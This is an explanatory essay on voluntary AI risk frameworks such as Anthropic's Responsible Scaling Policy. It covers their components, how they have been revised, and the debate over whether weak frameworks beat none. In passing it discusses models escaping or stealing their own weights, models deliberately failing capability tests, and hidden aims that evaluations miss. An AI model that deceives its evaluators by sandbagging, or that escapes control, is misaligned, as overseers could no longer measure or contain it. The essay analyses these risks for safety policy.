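# Whether voluntary AI risk frameworks are better than no commitments, and how they should be revised

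## What a voluntary risk framework is

A voluntary AI risk framework is a public document in which an AI developer sets out how it will measure and limit the catastrophic risks of its models. The developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. For each ability, it specifies tests, protections and usually what it promises to do if the protections are not ready in time. The developer writes the document itself and can change it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic's was the only one, people also used "RSP" to mean any framework of this kind.

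These frameworks cover very large harms. Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model, that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets almost the same bar for "severe harm". The frameworks mostly leave out misinformation, bias and privacy, which the companies deal with under other policies.

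### The five components

Much of the idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that in 2023 still went by the name ARC Evals. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, the group listed what a good policy should cover:

- **Limits:** which observations about a model's dangerous capabilities would indicate that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe. "Scaling" here means any increase in what AI systems can do, whether it comes from more computing power, better training or better tools.
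- **Protections:** which of the developer's current protective measures are necessary to contain catastrophic risk.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- **Response:** whether the developer is prepared to pause further improvements if a model passes a limit and the protections cannot catch up quickly, and to handle any dangerous model with enough caution.
- **Accountability:** how the developer makes sure that it carries out its commitments, how others can verify this and criticise the policy, and how the developer avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

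METR's worked example concerns biological weapons. METR wrote that a person with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon and might cause a pandemic with it. A language model that could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols in detail would make that expertise widely available, so the developer commits to testing its models for this ability.

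If a model turns out to have this capability, the developer must ensure two things. First, no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model's help with a weapon. The developer can restrict access, monitor use or train the model to refuse, but the safeguards must work with very high reliability. Second, the company's security must be strong enough that no malicious actor could steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or get round the restrictions in some other way.

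If the usage controls fall short, the developer does not deploy the model, even among its own staff. If security is too weak, withholding the model is not enough, because a thief could still steal the weights and run the model without the developer's filters. The developer then secures the weights as well as it can and, under the pause commitment, stops developing further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. If the controls and security are both adequate, work continues. This matters because METR expected the dangerous abilities to arrive together with very useful ones, for instance in medical research.

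METR applied the same reasoning to models that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. It also considered capabilities so extreme, such as the potential to cause human extinction, that adequate protection might need major advances in basic science. It suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely in response to such capabilities.

METR thought this conditional form had political appeal. Someone who expects disaster and someone who thinks such worries are premature can support the same policy, because development stops only when the tests find the danger. The policy therefore depends heavily on the tests. METR conceded that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building measurements that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms. The bioweapons example also doesn't specify how well a model must do on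 which test to count as dangerous, or what level of reliability counts as "very high". METR offered its examples as illustrations and best guesses, and each developer had to decide these details for itself.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic's first RSP took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic said it had received substantial advice from ARC Evals. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a first version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first version to 17 May 2024.

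Later that month, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. Each company was to publish its own framework. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies joined the commitments afterwards.

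By December 2025, twelve developers had published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), an updated edition of the earlier study, adds Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA to the original three. A separate assessment from the same month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also covers twelve developers. That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six of them as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

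The twelve documents differ widely. METR found measures against misuse of deployed models, some form of accountability and some provision for updates in all twelve. It found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. A third of the documents therefore lacked a condition for halting development, the feature that gave METR's original proposal its force. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but mostly separate from mass-casualty risk.

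The leading developers have kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic's current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It builds on a complete rewrite in February 2026, which separated what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Google DeepMind is on version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the reason was that the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying it two weeks later. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, the company rated a model at the framework's top level, Critical, for the first time, because of its hacking ability.

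### AI Safety Levels, and what the first policy left open

Anthropic built its first RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Models at higher levels are more dangerous and require stricter measures. Containment measures address the risk of merely possessing a model, since somebody might steal it or it might escape during internal use, while deployment measures address the risk of people using it.

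| Level | What the model can do | Containment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Plainly no risk of catastrophe: a 2018 language model, a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous ability, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Current good practice, such as usage policies and training the model to refuse harmful requests |
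| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat and that states can defeat only at significant expense | Strong misuse prevention; intensive attempts by experts to break the safeguards |
| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trains ASL-3 models | To be defined | To be defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It measured the misuse risk that marks ASL-3 against what search engines and textbooks already offered, and excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. It promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build stronger models before it could comply with the safety procedures for their level.

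Anthropic deliberately left the ASL-4 row blank. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist today, but the higher ASLs would cover systems that nobody had built, and Anthropic compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". It expected any definitions it wrote in 2023 to become outdated, so it promised to define each level before training models of the level below. It included some early thoughts on ASL-4 but warned that the final version would probably be very different. For models beyond ASL-3, the pause commitment referred to procedures that did not yet exist, so Anthropic was bound by its promise to write them in time.

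According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance in March 2025, reasoning that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in discrete levels. In the same update it added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, gave more detail on the safeguards that automated AI research would require, and committed to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In 2023 a model could be called "ASL-3", but since October 2024 "ASL" has referred only to a set of safeguards. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The company now uses the levels to describe protections it already has in place, and it has given up fixed lists of controls for future models because it considers them too rigid.

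The 2023 tests were also rough. A model would reach ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at half of a specified set of tasks. Anthropic was still developing its tests for biological weapons with outside experts, and it acknowledged that such evaluations were "fundamentally difficult" and that people disagreed about the threats themselves. A year later it withdrew the autonomy threshold as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the danger was, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level called for ASL-3. The first policy had also called for a sixfold buffer, measured in scale, between a model that passes the tests and one that has the dangerous capability. Anthropic reported in a review of its first year that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques and had relied on observation and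 rough estimates.

Anthropic also decided on changes to the policy itself. In the current version, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Nobody outside this structure has to agree. OpenAI doesn't need outside agreement on its safeguards either. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends them, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

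Like Anthropic's 2023 framework, OpenAI's 2025 framework left some safeguards unspecified. It has detailed standards for models at its High level, such as one that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. For the Critical level, where a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI had not specified the safeguards and committed to halting further development until it had. This commitment is safer than leaving the requirement blank, because development stops by default. But the company still decides which safeguards are sufficient, and does so when strict ones would be most expensive for it.

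### Better than what?

Whether a voluntary risk framework is good depends on what it is compared with. People have compared frameworks with no commitments, binding law, and a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and they have often misunderstood one another because they were making different comparisons.

The question here is whether published frameworks make a catastrophe less likely than it would be if the same developers, with the same rivals, investors and laws, had published none. A developer without a framework may still test its models and protect their weights, so a framework's effect includes only what would not have happened without it. For example, the ASL-2 deployment measures in Anthropic's first RSP overlapped substantially with promises the company had made to the White House two months earlier, and Anthropic stated that the policy did not alter its current products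 beyond safety practices it already followed. Nearly all of the policy's effect had to come later, at ASL-3, where the company expected "difficult, binding constraints". Because nobody can count the catastrophes a framework has averted, the evidence has to come from developers' conduct, such as a delayed release or a security upgrade that the company would otherwise have put off.

Early advocates of voluntary frameworks did not claim that frameworks were better than law or a halt. METR thought that wide adoption of good RSPs would significantly reduce risk relative to "business as usual", but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It revised its wording on this in October 2023 after some readers worried that METR would seem to endorse RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for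 an immediate, global and reliable pause. Views on both points varied within METR. A person can consistently want a worldwide halt, think every existing framework inadequate, and still judge that a company is less dangerous with a framework than without one.

Law and a halt matter to the narrower question only if a framework makes either of them more or less likely. METR hoped that companies would try out tests and procedures, and that governments could then draw on that experience, and on the people who had it, when they wrote rules. California has since legally required large developers to publish and comply with a framework, though the developers still write the contents. The opposite effect is just as easy to imagine, since a government that sees companies restraining themselves may feel less need to legislate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei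 (2026), rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable and proposes legislation, presenting his company's voluntary measures as first steps towards it. If legislators also treat such measures as first steps, the framework's effect on policy adds to whatever good it does inside the company. If they treat them as a reason to wait, a framework could make one developer somewhat safer and still leave the world worse off.

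## The case that a rough framework is better than none

In October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its first policy, three people who had worked on the idea of such policies defended it in online posts. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, gave the fullest argument. Christiano, an alignment researcher, studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and METR credited him with many of the ideas in its own proposal. Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, wrote for people campaigning for an immediate pause. He worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, explained why he was promoting frameworks even though he would halt AI development if he could. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the three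 was neutral, but all took the risk of human extinction seriously.

Their shared argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI developers are unprepared for much more powerful systems. They lack the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman AI without considerable risk, and the security and internal controls even to train it safely.
2. Present systems are weak enough that a developer can defensibly carry on, but only with a good plan for detecting rising risk and reacting to it.
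3. A developer that publishes such a plan feels more urgency about finishing its protections, and is more likely to pause if it can't finish them in time.
4. Outsiders can criticise a definite plan much more effectively than a vague promise to be safe.
5. People who fear AI and people who think the fear premature can both support a pause that depends on evidence.
6. So even a preliminary framework makes a developer less dangerous than it would be with none.

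Christiano also expected frameworks to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations if he believed the opposite.

### How the premises hold up

Karnofsky saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI able to transform the world would arrive within a few years, too soon for anyone to realistically finish the protections. Information security alone could take years, and alignment needed breakthroughs that nobody could schedule. If such AI came fairly soon on the 2023 trajectory, he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent.

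He preferred a global pause, backed by law, on more capable general AI, the chips used to train it and the algorithms behind it. It might have to last for decades. He didn't expect to get this, and he worried about the partial pause that campaigners might get instead. A ban in some countries could send researchers to others. A ban on only large training runs would let companies keep improving algorithms and accumulating hardware, so progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Christiano had a similar worry about pausing large training runs only in the West.

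The claim that developers could defensibly carry on is more doubtful. A commenter on Christiano's post, who had helped draft the testing method for Anthropic's policy, accepted the claim for an individual company but thought the world as a whole was not being sensible. The commenter saw perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance that better tools and further training could overcome the key limitations of the AI agents available then. The claim is also dated, since OpenAI has now rated one of its own models at the top level of its framework. But the case that a framework is better than none doesn't depend on this claim. The claim about present risk supports the stronger conclusion that continuing under a framework is acceptable.

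Writing a framework creates urgency mostly by making a company plan. METR pointed out that a developer has to decide which capabilities its present protections can't handle, which tests matter most and which protections to improve first. Once the company has promised not to train a certain kind of model without better security, the security team has a deadline. Greenblatt argued, in a dialogue with a more sceptical Habryka, that a written policy also helps employees who want to object internally or blow the whistle (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*). Hubinger added that companies might agree to all this early on because the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies give up possible future value more readily than value they already have.

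Hubinger mainly argued that anyone who wants a pause and not a permanent stop presumably has some condition in mind for resuming, and could ask developers to write that condition into their frameworks. He distinguished tests of what a model could do if it tried, which he thought developers could already run well, from tests of what a model would try to do, which he thought nobody could yet run. He considered tests of ability enough while models are too weak to take control from humans. For stronger models, he wanted developers to openly leave a gap in their frameworks for the missing tests. Development would stay blocked until researchers could fill that gap, which would require understanding the inner workings of models well enough to rule out hidden aims.

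One reader answered that the right condition for resuming was a much clearer scientific understanding of how to build such systems without a large risk of extinction, and that nobody could yet turn this into a benchmark. Hubinger's gap allows for this if the developer treats a missing requirement as a reason to stop. But a developer under commercial pressure may instead fill the gap with whatever tests it has.

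Christiano's premise about criticism is easier to accept, and his own post illustrates it, because he could list particular faults in Anthropic's policy only after Anthropic had published one. The commenter who had worked on the testing method suggested other criticisms. Critics could describe dangers that might arise before a model reaches the tested ability, show how a test might miss that ability, propose better tests or point out ambiguous definitions. They could also argue that Anthropic tested too rarely, since a model might exceed the intended limit between evaluations. The commenter worried that such criticism would teach companies to say as little as possible about safety, and suggested that anyone criticising a company's framework should also name the prominent companies that had none and say that having none was worse.

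As for broad appeal, Karnofsky had in mind three groups who would reject his preferred pause: people who find catastrophic risk far-fetched, people who expect safety research to keep up with it, and people who think it small enough that America's lead over other countries matters more. All of them might accept a pause under specified conditions. They could accept those conditions without ruling out others, so people could revise the list later. A year later, in *The current state of RSPs*, Stein-Perlman (2024) still counted this among the idea's attractions, because people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may agree about how to respond to them.

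Frameworks appealed less to the people most worried about AI, many of whom objected strongly in the comments on these posts. Karnofsky replied that he had aimed the compromise at people who wanted less caution than he did, because reaching agreement with them was most likely to produce progress. That is a reasonable political judgement, but it means the "both camps" premise was only half true from the start.

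### Christiano's estimates

Christiano believed that a very good framework, effectively implemented, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk, but he did not think the remaining risk would be acceptable. It could still include a 1 percent risk of extinction, and he thought people could reasonably complain that private companies causing such a risk were not "responsible". He wrote that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk of global catastrophe above 10 percent even if every developer adopted a very good framework. He therefore had doubts about the name "responsible scaling policy", which could give a false sense of security.

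Christiano based the tenfold figure on his expectation that strong signs of dangerous capabilities would appear before anything catastrophic happened. He thought realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. He later explained that the factor of ten reflected the probability of getting such evidence in time, assuming very good implementation. If warnings come first in nine out of ten cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, and people respond well every time, a tenth of the risk remains.

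One commenter called the claim "wild", arguing that the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment is, and that it would be something of a coincidence if the effort required fell within the range people are likely to make. If alignment is easy, the commenter argued, developers will probably manage without a framework, and if it is extremely hard, a little more time wouldn't be enough. The commenter thought that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. The commenter also guessed that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe only from about 60 to about 50 percent, but withdrew this forecast in March 2026.

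Christiano replied that a very good framework would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. He didn't know whether the world could sustain one, but thought it much more feasible once people had both good safety standards and significant evidence of danger. He also doubted that effort would stay within its usual range after a $10 trillion industry had stopped for years over safety, and estimated that high effort would then be around a thousand times greater than low effort. If this still failed, he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a good understanding of the risk would let the world hold off for many years. The commenter moved slightly towards his view, to a reduction of about 1.25-fold. Greenblatt, who accepted most of Christiano's post, thought fivefold was more realistic than tenfold.

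This answers the objection well, but it makes the figure much less useful for judging voluntary frameworks. Christiano wrote that when he talked about a tenfold reduction, he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". His estimate therefore assumes that governments would impose very good standards on everyone. He claimed only that a preliminary policy a company publishes voluntarily would "meaningfully reduce risk", and he didn't say by how much.

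His other estimate was about an actual threshold, the one Anthropic set for ASL-3. He thought the probability that it would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe was "well over 90%". The commenter who had worked on the method basically agreed, but stressed that the details of the testing mattered, because a carelessly tested model can look weaker than it is. The method counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10 percent of the time, allowed about $1,000 of computing per task, and called for good supporting software and extra training on similar tasks.

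The estimate measures only how likely the threshold is to give warning in time, not how the developer will respond. Christiano thought that almost all of the risk came from failing to manage dangers after they had appeared. A threshold that gives early warning is also hard to keep, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew the autonomy part of this one. If a threshold is low enough to give ample warning, the developer will often later consider it a false alarm.

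### What Christiano wanted fixed

Christiano liked that Anthropic's policy named concrete test results that would trigger stronger safeguards, stated a security goal, and required the board to approve a definition of ASL-4 before the company scaled past ASL-3. He also valued its early sketch of ASL-4, which included security against determined states and a positive argument that the model was safe. He expected that argument to need new science.

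Christiano also identified specific faults. The evaluations were "extremely rough and preliminary", and he wanted tests more clearly related to risk. He thought outsiders could not have confidence in Anthropic's security without suitable audits and simulated attacks, which to his knowledge nobody had yet laid out. He considered board approval of changes to the policy much better than nothing, but would have preferred effective independent oversight. He also wanted more detail about ASL-4, so that people could debate it in advance. If Anthropic couldn't yet provide that, he thought it could at least describe how it would decide whether a given set of safety measures was adequate.

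Developers can improve rough tests through research and practice, and they have their own reasons to do so. But more experience with testing will not lead a company to accept audits and independent oversight, which require it to give up some control.

### From a very good framework to a rough one

A rough framework doesn't necessarily reduce risk just because a very good one would reduce it greatly. For a framework to prevent a catastrophe, the tests have to catch the danger in time, the developer has to act on the result, and the action has to be sufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these happens 97 percent of the time, independently of the others. Then all three happen about 91 percent of the time, and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe falls to about 0.9 percent. If each happens half the time, all three happen in one case out of eight, and the same risk falls only to 8.75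 percent. If the developer never acts on the results, the risk doesn't fall at all, however good the tests are.

Some of that one-in-eight success would also have happened without a framework. Still, reducing the risk of extinction by even one percentage point would be worth a great deal. The case for a rough framework therefore requires only some real effect and no larger harm elsewhere, not a tenfold reduction. A rough framework could have such an effect if people improved it before the dangerous models arrived, or if it created urgency as it stands.

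METR expected early policies to improve. It thought more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, and developers would work out the details by following them. Karnofsky likewise wanted someone to make a first attempt, learn from its shortcomings and try again. Other developers soon followed Anthropic, more or less as METR had hoped.

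Anthropic's first policy left ASL-4 blank, which made it a good test of whether the gaps would be closed too. Greenblatt called the policy an IOU on the most important questions. He gave a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would publish ASL-4 evaluations and some specific safeguards within two years, assuming no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed with the estimate but was much more troubled by the 40 percent chance that Anthropic wouldn't. He feared that by then so many safety researchers would depend on good relations with the AI companies that few people could effectively hold Anthropic to its promise.

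Anthropic partly kept its promise to define each next level's evaluations in advance. Hubinger later pointed out that the policy specified ASL-4 thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it. But Anthropic also dropped the promise. Developers do revise their frameworks, then, but they choose the revisions, which can weaken the frameworks as well as strengthen them.

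Habryka saw a tension between using a framework to predict what a company will do and using it to bind the company. If companies expect the public to hold them to every line, they will avoid making demanding commitments. Greenblatt thought it was mostly good for a framework to make retreating from safety measures harder, and that companies could label some parts as firm policy and others as tentative guesses.

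The security requirements in Anthropic's first policy show how much urgency a rough framework might create. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a critic argued that these requirements could hardly force a pause, because they were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. A defender conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause, but replied that Anthropic had to finish the work before it had an ASL-3 model. Both may be right, because a requirement of this kind is unlikely to stop development for long but can make a company build protections earlier than it otherwise would.

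Greenblatt ended up close to this position. Looking back on the dialogue, he wished he had said that AI companies probably wouldn't pause unilaterally, and that the hope for voluntary frameworks lay in building consensus or motivating work on protections. Karnofsky has since gone further and denied that frameworks were ever meant as promises to pause regardless of what rivals do. If a pause is unlikely, the 2023 case for a rough framework rests mainly on urgency, and it depends on whether developers with frameworks finished their protections sooner than they would have without them.

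## The case that weak frameworks do harm

In October 2023 Siméon Campos published an essay arguing that frameworks like Anthropic's would, by default, do more harm than good. Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power, and about ten months helping European and international bodies write standards for AI. He supported rigorous tests and requiring companies to meet safety requirements before they continue. But other industries already did both as part of risk management, and he thought the AI companies had left out its most important steps.

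### The comparison with ISO 31000

Campos compared METR's five components with ISO 31000, a general guideline on managing risk from the International Organization for Standardization. He considered it a low bar, and reported that risk experts in the medical device industry thought such standards extremely weak. The method behind them has six steps:

1. Decide how likely and how severe a harm the organisation will accept. American regulators, for example, require reactor designs with an expected rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years.
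2. Search systematically for everything that could go wrong.
3. Estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk, using expert forecasts where there are few past accidents to count.
4. Change the design, the safeguards or the permitted uses until every risk is within the accepted level.
5. Keep checking that the estimates still hold and that nothing major is missing.
6. Report the results, above all to the people who bear the risk.

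Campos thought capability tests belonged in the fifth step, and that the AI companies were using them as a substitute for the third. He matched the components to the standard like this:

| METR's component | Closest part of ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Criteria for how much risk the organisation may take | Any likelihood of harm, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
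| Protections and evaluation | Analysing risks and comparing them with the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including capabilities that become dangerous in combination |
| Response | Plans for treating each risk | A level of risk that the safeguards have to achieve |
| Accountability | Monitoring, review and reporting | Reports to the people at risk before a release (Anthropic planned to report afterwards) |

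Campos considered the lack of any stated level of acceptable risk the worst failure. Anthropic's first policy said an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world or steal its own weights. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant a chance of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He doubted that Anthropic could show the chance was below 1 in 1,000, and he found the other two figures alarming.

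The total risk depends heavily on what "unlikely" means. Suppose twelve developers each independently run such a risk every year. The chance of at least one escape in a year is about 72 percent if "unlikely" means one in ten, 11 percent if it means one in a hundred, and 1 percent if it means one in a thousand. If a model did escape, nobody could tell whether its developer had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

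Capability thresholds had the same problem. METR had suggested a limit at the point where a model could make most people with a life sciences degree as effective at developing a bioweapon as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked why the threshold should be "most" of them, and whether 10 percent would be acceptable. He saw no way to answer without a statement such as "at most a 0.1 percent chance of killing 1 percent of humanity".

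Like AI developers today, nuclear engineers in the 1970s had too few accidents to work from, but they learned to estimate risk by practising. Their experience counts against the objection that nobody can calculate such numbers for AI, though Campos agreed that people understand reactors far better than language models. In risk management, "we don't know" counts as a failure, because the organisation has to show that the risk is low. None of the leading developers could have shown this in 2023, so the rule, applied strictly, would have stopped them, which makes Campos's proposal closer to a pause than its technical language suggests.

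He also criticised the lack of any process for finding unexpected dangers, noting that the Chernobyl engineers had not thought their accident possible. When he asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, several answered above 1 percent, some as high as 5 percent. The poll was informal, and later events have barely tested its estimates. Anthropic has run models under ASL-3 safeguards for 19 months, since May 2025, without a catastrophe, but even a 5 percent yearly risk would leave about a 92 percent chance of getting through that period safely.

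Campos's last major complaint was about what he called the "white knight clause". METR had suggested that a developer could keep scaling if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Campos objected that every AI company believes it is one of the good ones, so every company could use the clause. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

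### From insufficient to harmful

Most of these points show only that the frameworks were insufficient, which their advocates had already conceded, as one defender complained in a comment under the essay. Campos argued more briefly that the frameworks would do harm by misleading policymakers. METR's general proposal could in theory support very demanding commitments, but a company could adopt weak ones under the same name. Campos expected companies to promote the weak version to governments. Officials would struggle to tell the two apart, because they differed in details and neither quantified the risk. They would probably accept the weak version, since it seemed to offer safety without sacrificing progress.

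Campos thought the companies were already overselling their frameworks. Anthropic described its safeguards as appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophe, yet it had specified the ASL-3 safeguards while still working out how large the biological risk was. METR had published a graph with a "safe region" without arguing that real risks would follow the curve. Campos wrote that if ASL-3 systems carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling".

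Advocates answered that the frameworks were first versions and would improve. Campos asked for an example of an industry that had substantially strengthened such a framework within five years. Aviation had done it over decades, and only after many crashes. Karnofsky replied that a single company can usually revise its policy faster than an industry can revise its standards. He was right about that, but Campos had asked whether revisions make frameworks substantially stronger, and the record there is mixed.

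### The pause advocates' objection

Campaigners for a halt rejected the premise that developers could scale safely at all. In its first-hand account, *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, Control AI says it formed in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It opposed developers' scaling policies because it believed they would let companies build ever more powerful models "without limits or guardrails". That is too strong a description of Anthropic's policy, which included a conditional promise to pause. The group also wrote that the major companies themselves put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 25 percent. That range appears to come from a podcast remark by Anthropic's chief executive, who was not speaking for the other companies and was describing the chance of things going badly wrong, a broader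 outcome than extinction.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, made a more careful version of the argument. The government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, and MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) found most of these requests reasonable. But MIRI objected that developers went on to stronger systems by default, and that even the most conscientious gave only vague conditions for stopping. It considered this a recipe for disaster, though a more dignified one than scaling without acknowledging the problem.

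Much of the argument was about the word "responsible". In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka thought the name implied that a company could clearly scale responsibly, and that continuing to scale was the norm. He suggested "conditional pause commitments" instead, with each company stating when it would stop and when it would resume. Greenblatt agreed that the name was misleading but doubted that it mattered much. Christiano also had doubts about the name, but in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* he saw some value in developers claiming to be responsible, because critics could then challenge them to defend the claim. One reader of his post objected that the whole approach assumed further scaling "can be risk managed".

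Hubinger defended frameworks in *RSPs are pauses done right*, complaining that pause campaigners had no coherent policy to offer, while frameworks were at least concrete. Karnofsky called frameworks a good compromise and said he was uncomfortable with people fighting an improvement because others might mistake it for enough. A commenter replied that an improvement people mistake for enough may not be an improvement, and compared the talk of compromise to negotiating with a killer over how many limbs to lose.

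The critics described several ways a framework could leave the world worse off than no framework would, and different evidence bears on each.

### False reassurance

People who believe that a company has the danger under control may stop looking for other protection. One test of this is whether officials cite frameworks as a reason to drop audits or delay laws, or instead use the gaps in frameworks to demand more protection.

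METR edited its post in October 2023 to prevent this misreading, and the edited version does not contain the phrase "pragmatic middle ground", which campaigners had quoted against it. Such changes could correct the impression of careful readers, but probably not that of a busy minister who saw the word "responsible". Control AI says that the summit's final statement endorsed neither scaling nor scaling policies, and that the British prime minister declined to use the term even when asked directly. If so, the reassurance failed on that occasion, though Control AI credits its own campaign for this.

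A clearer example comes from the AI safety field, where many people understood Anthropic's policy to mean that the company would either protect its most capable future models from theft by states or pause. In a comment on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Habryka recalled people telling him that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he replied that China would steal the models, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing this, so it must be possible. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, wrote that he saw no plausible way to achieve such security within about two years without a pause or a comparable slowdown.

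This is one person's recollection, but it connects a specific promise to a mistaken belief and a strategy that depended on that belief. Another commenter, who had discussed state-proof security with funders and policy researchers, had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's policy. The false reassurance may therefore have been common in some circles and absent from others.

### The burden of proof

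Campos's method requires a developer to show that its system is safe. Critics feared that frameworks would reverse this, letting a company continue until somebody proved its model dangerous. One critic summed up the frameworks as a request that companies at least check whether the system was about to kill everyone.

A defender replied that a good framework does put the burden on the developer, which has to make a safety argument before each risky step. In 2023 that argument was simply that the model had failed at tasks much easier than anything catastrophic. The defender thought this kept the risk below 1 percent for the time being, but expected the argument to stop working eventually, because a model might become capable enough to fail tests on purpose or its abilities might jump between rounds of testing. Habryka also doubted that any safety benchmark could withstand billions of dollars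 of pressure on companies to pass it.

The best evidence of where the burden of proof lies is what a developer does when its tests are inconclusive. The critics are right if it carries on as before and wrong if it adds protections. In one case, Anthropic accepted the burden. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

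But Anthropic could implement these safeguards without great sacrifice. When the next level threatened to require a pause, it rewrote the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Karnofsky thinks the old rules would have distorted the company's public risk assessments, because staff would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that its protections were adequate. The developer had the burden of proof, but it also judged whether it had met that burden.

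### Legitimacy for racing

Companies might also use frameworks to make continued development look like the moderate position. In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe, who wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, wrote that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme view. They said that others had repeated this framing to them in meetings. They also accused safety researchers of lying, saying that many endorsed frameworks loudly while privately believing that a sane world would stop. They singled out Christiano for his silence and said that companies were using his idea to "safety-wash scaling".

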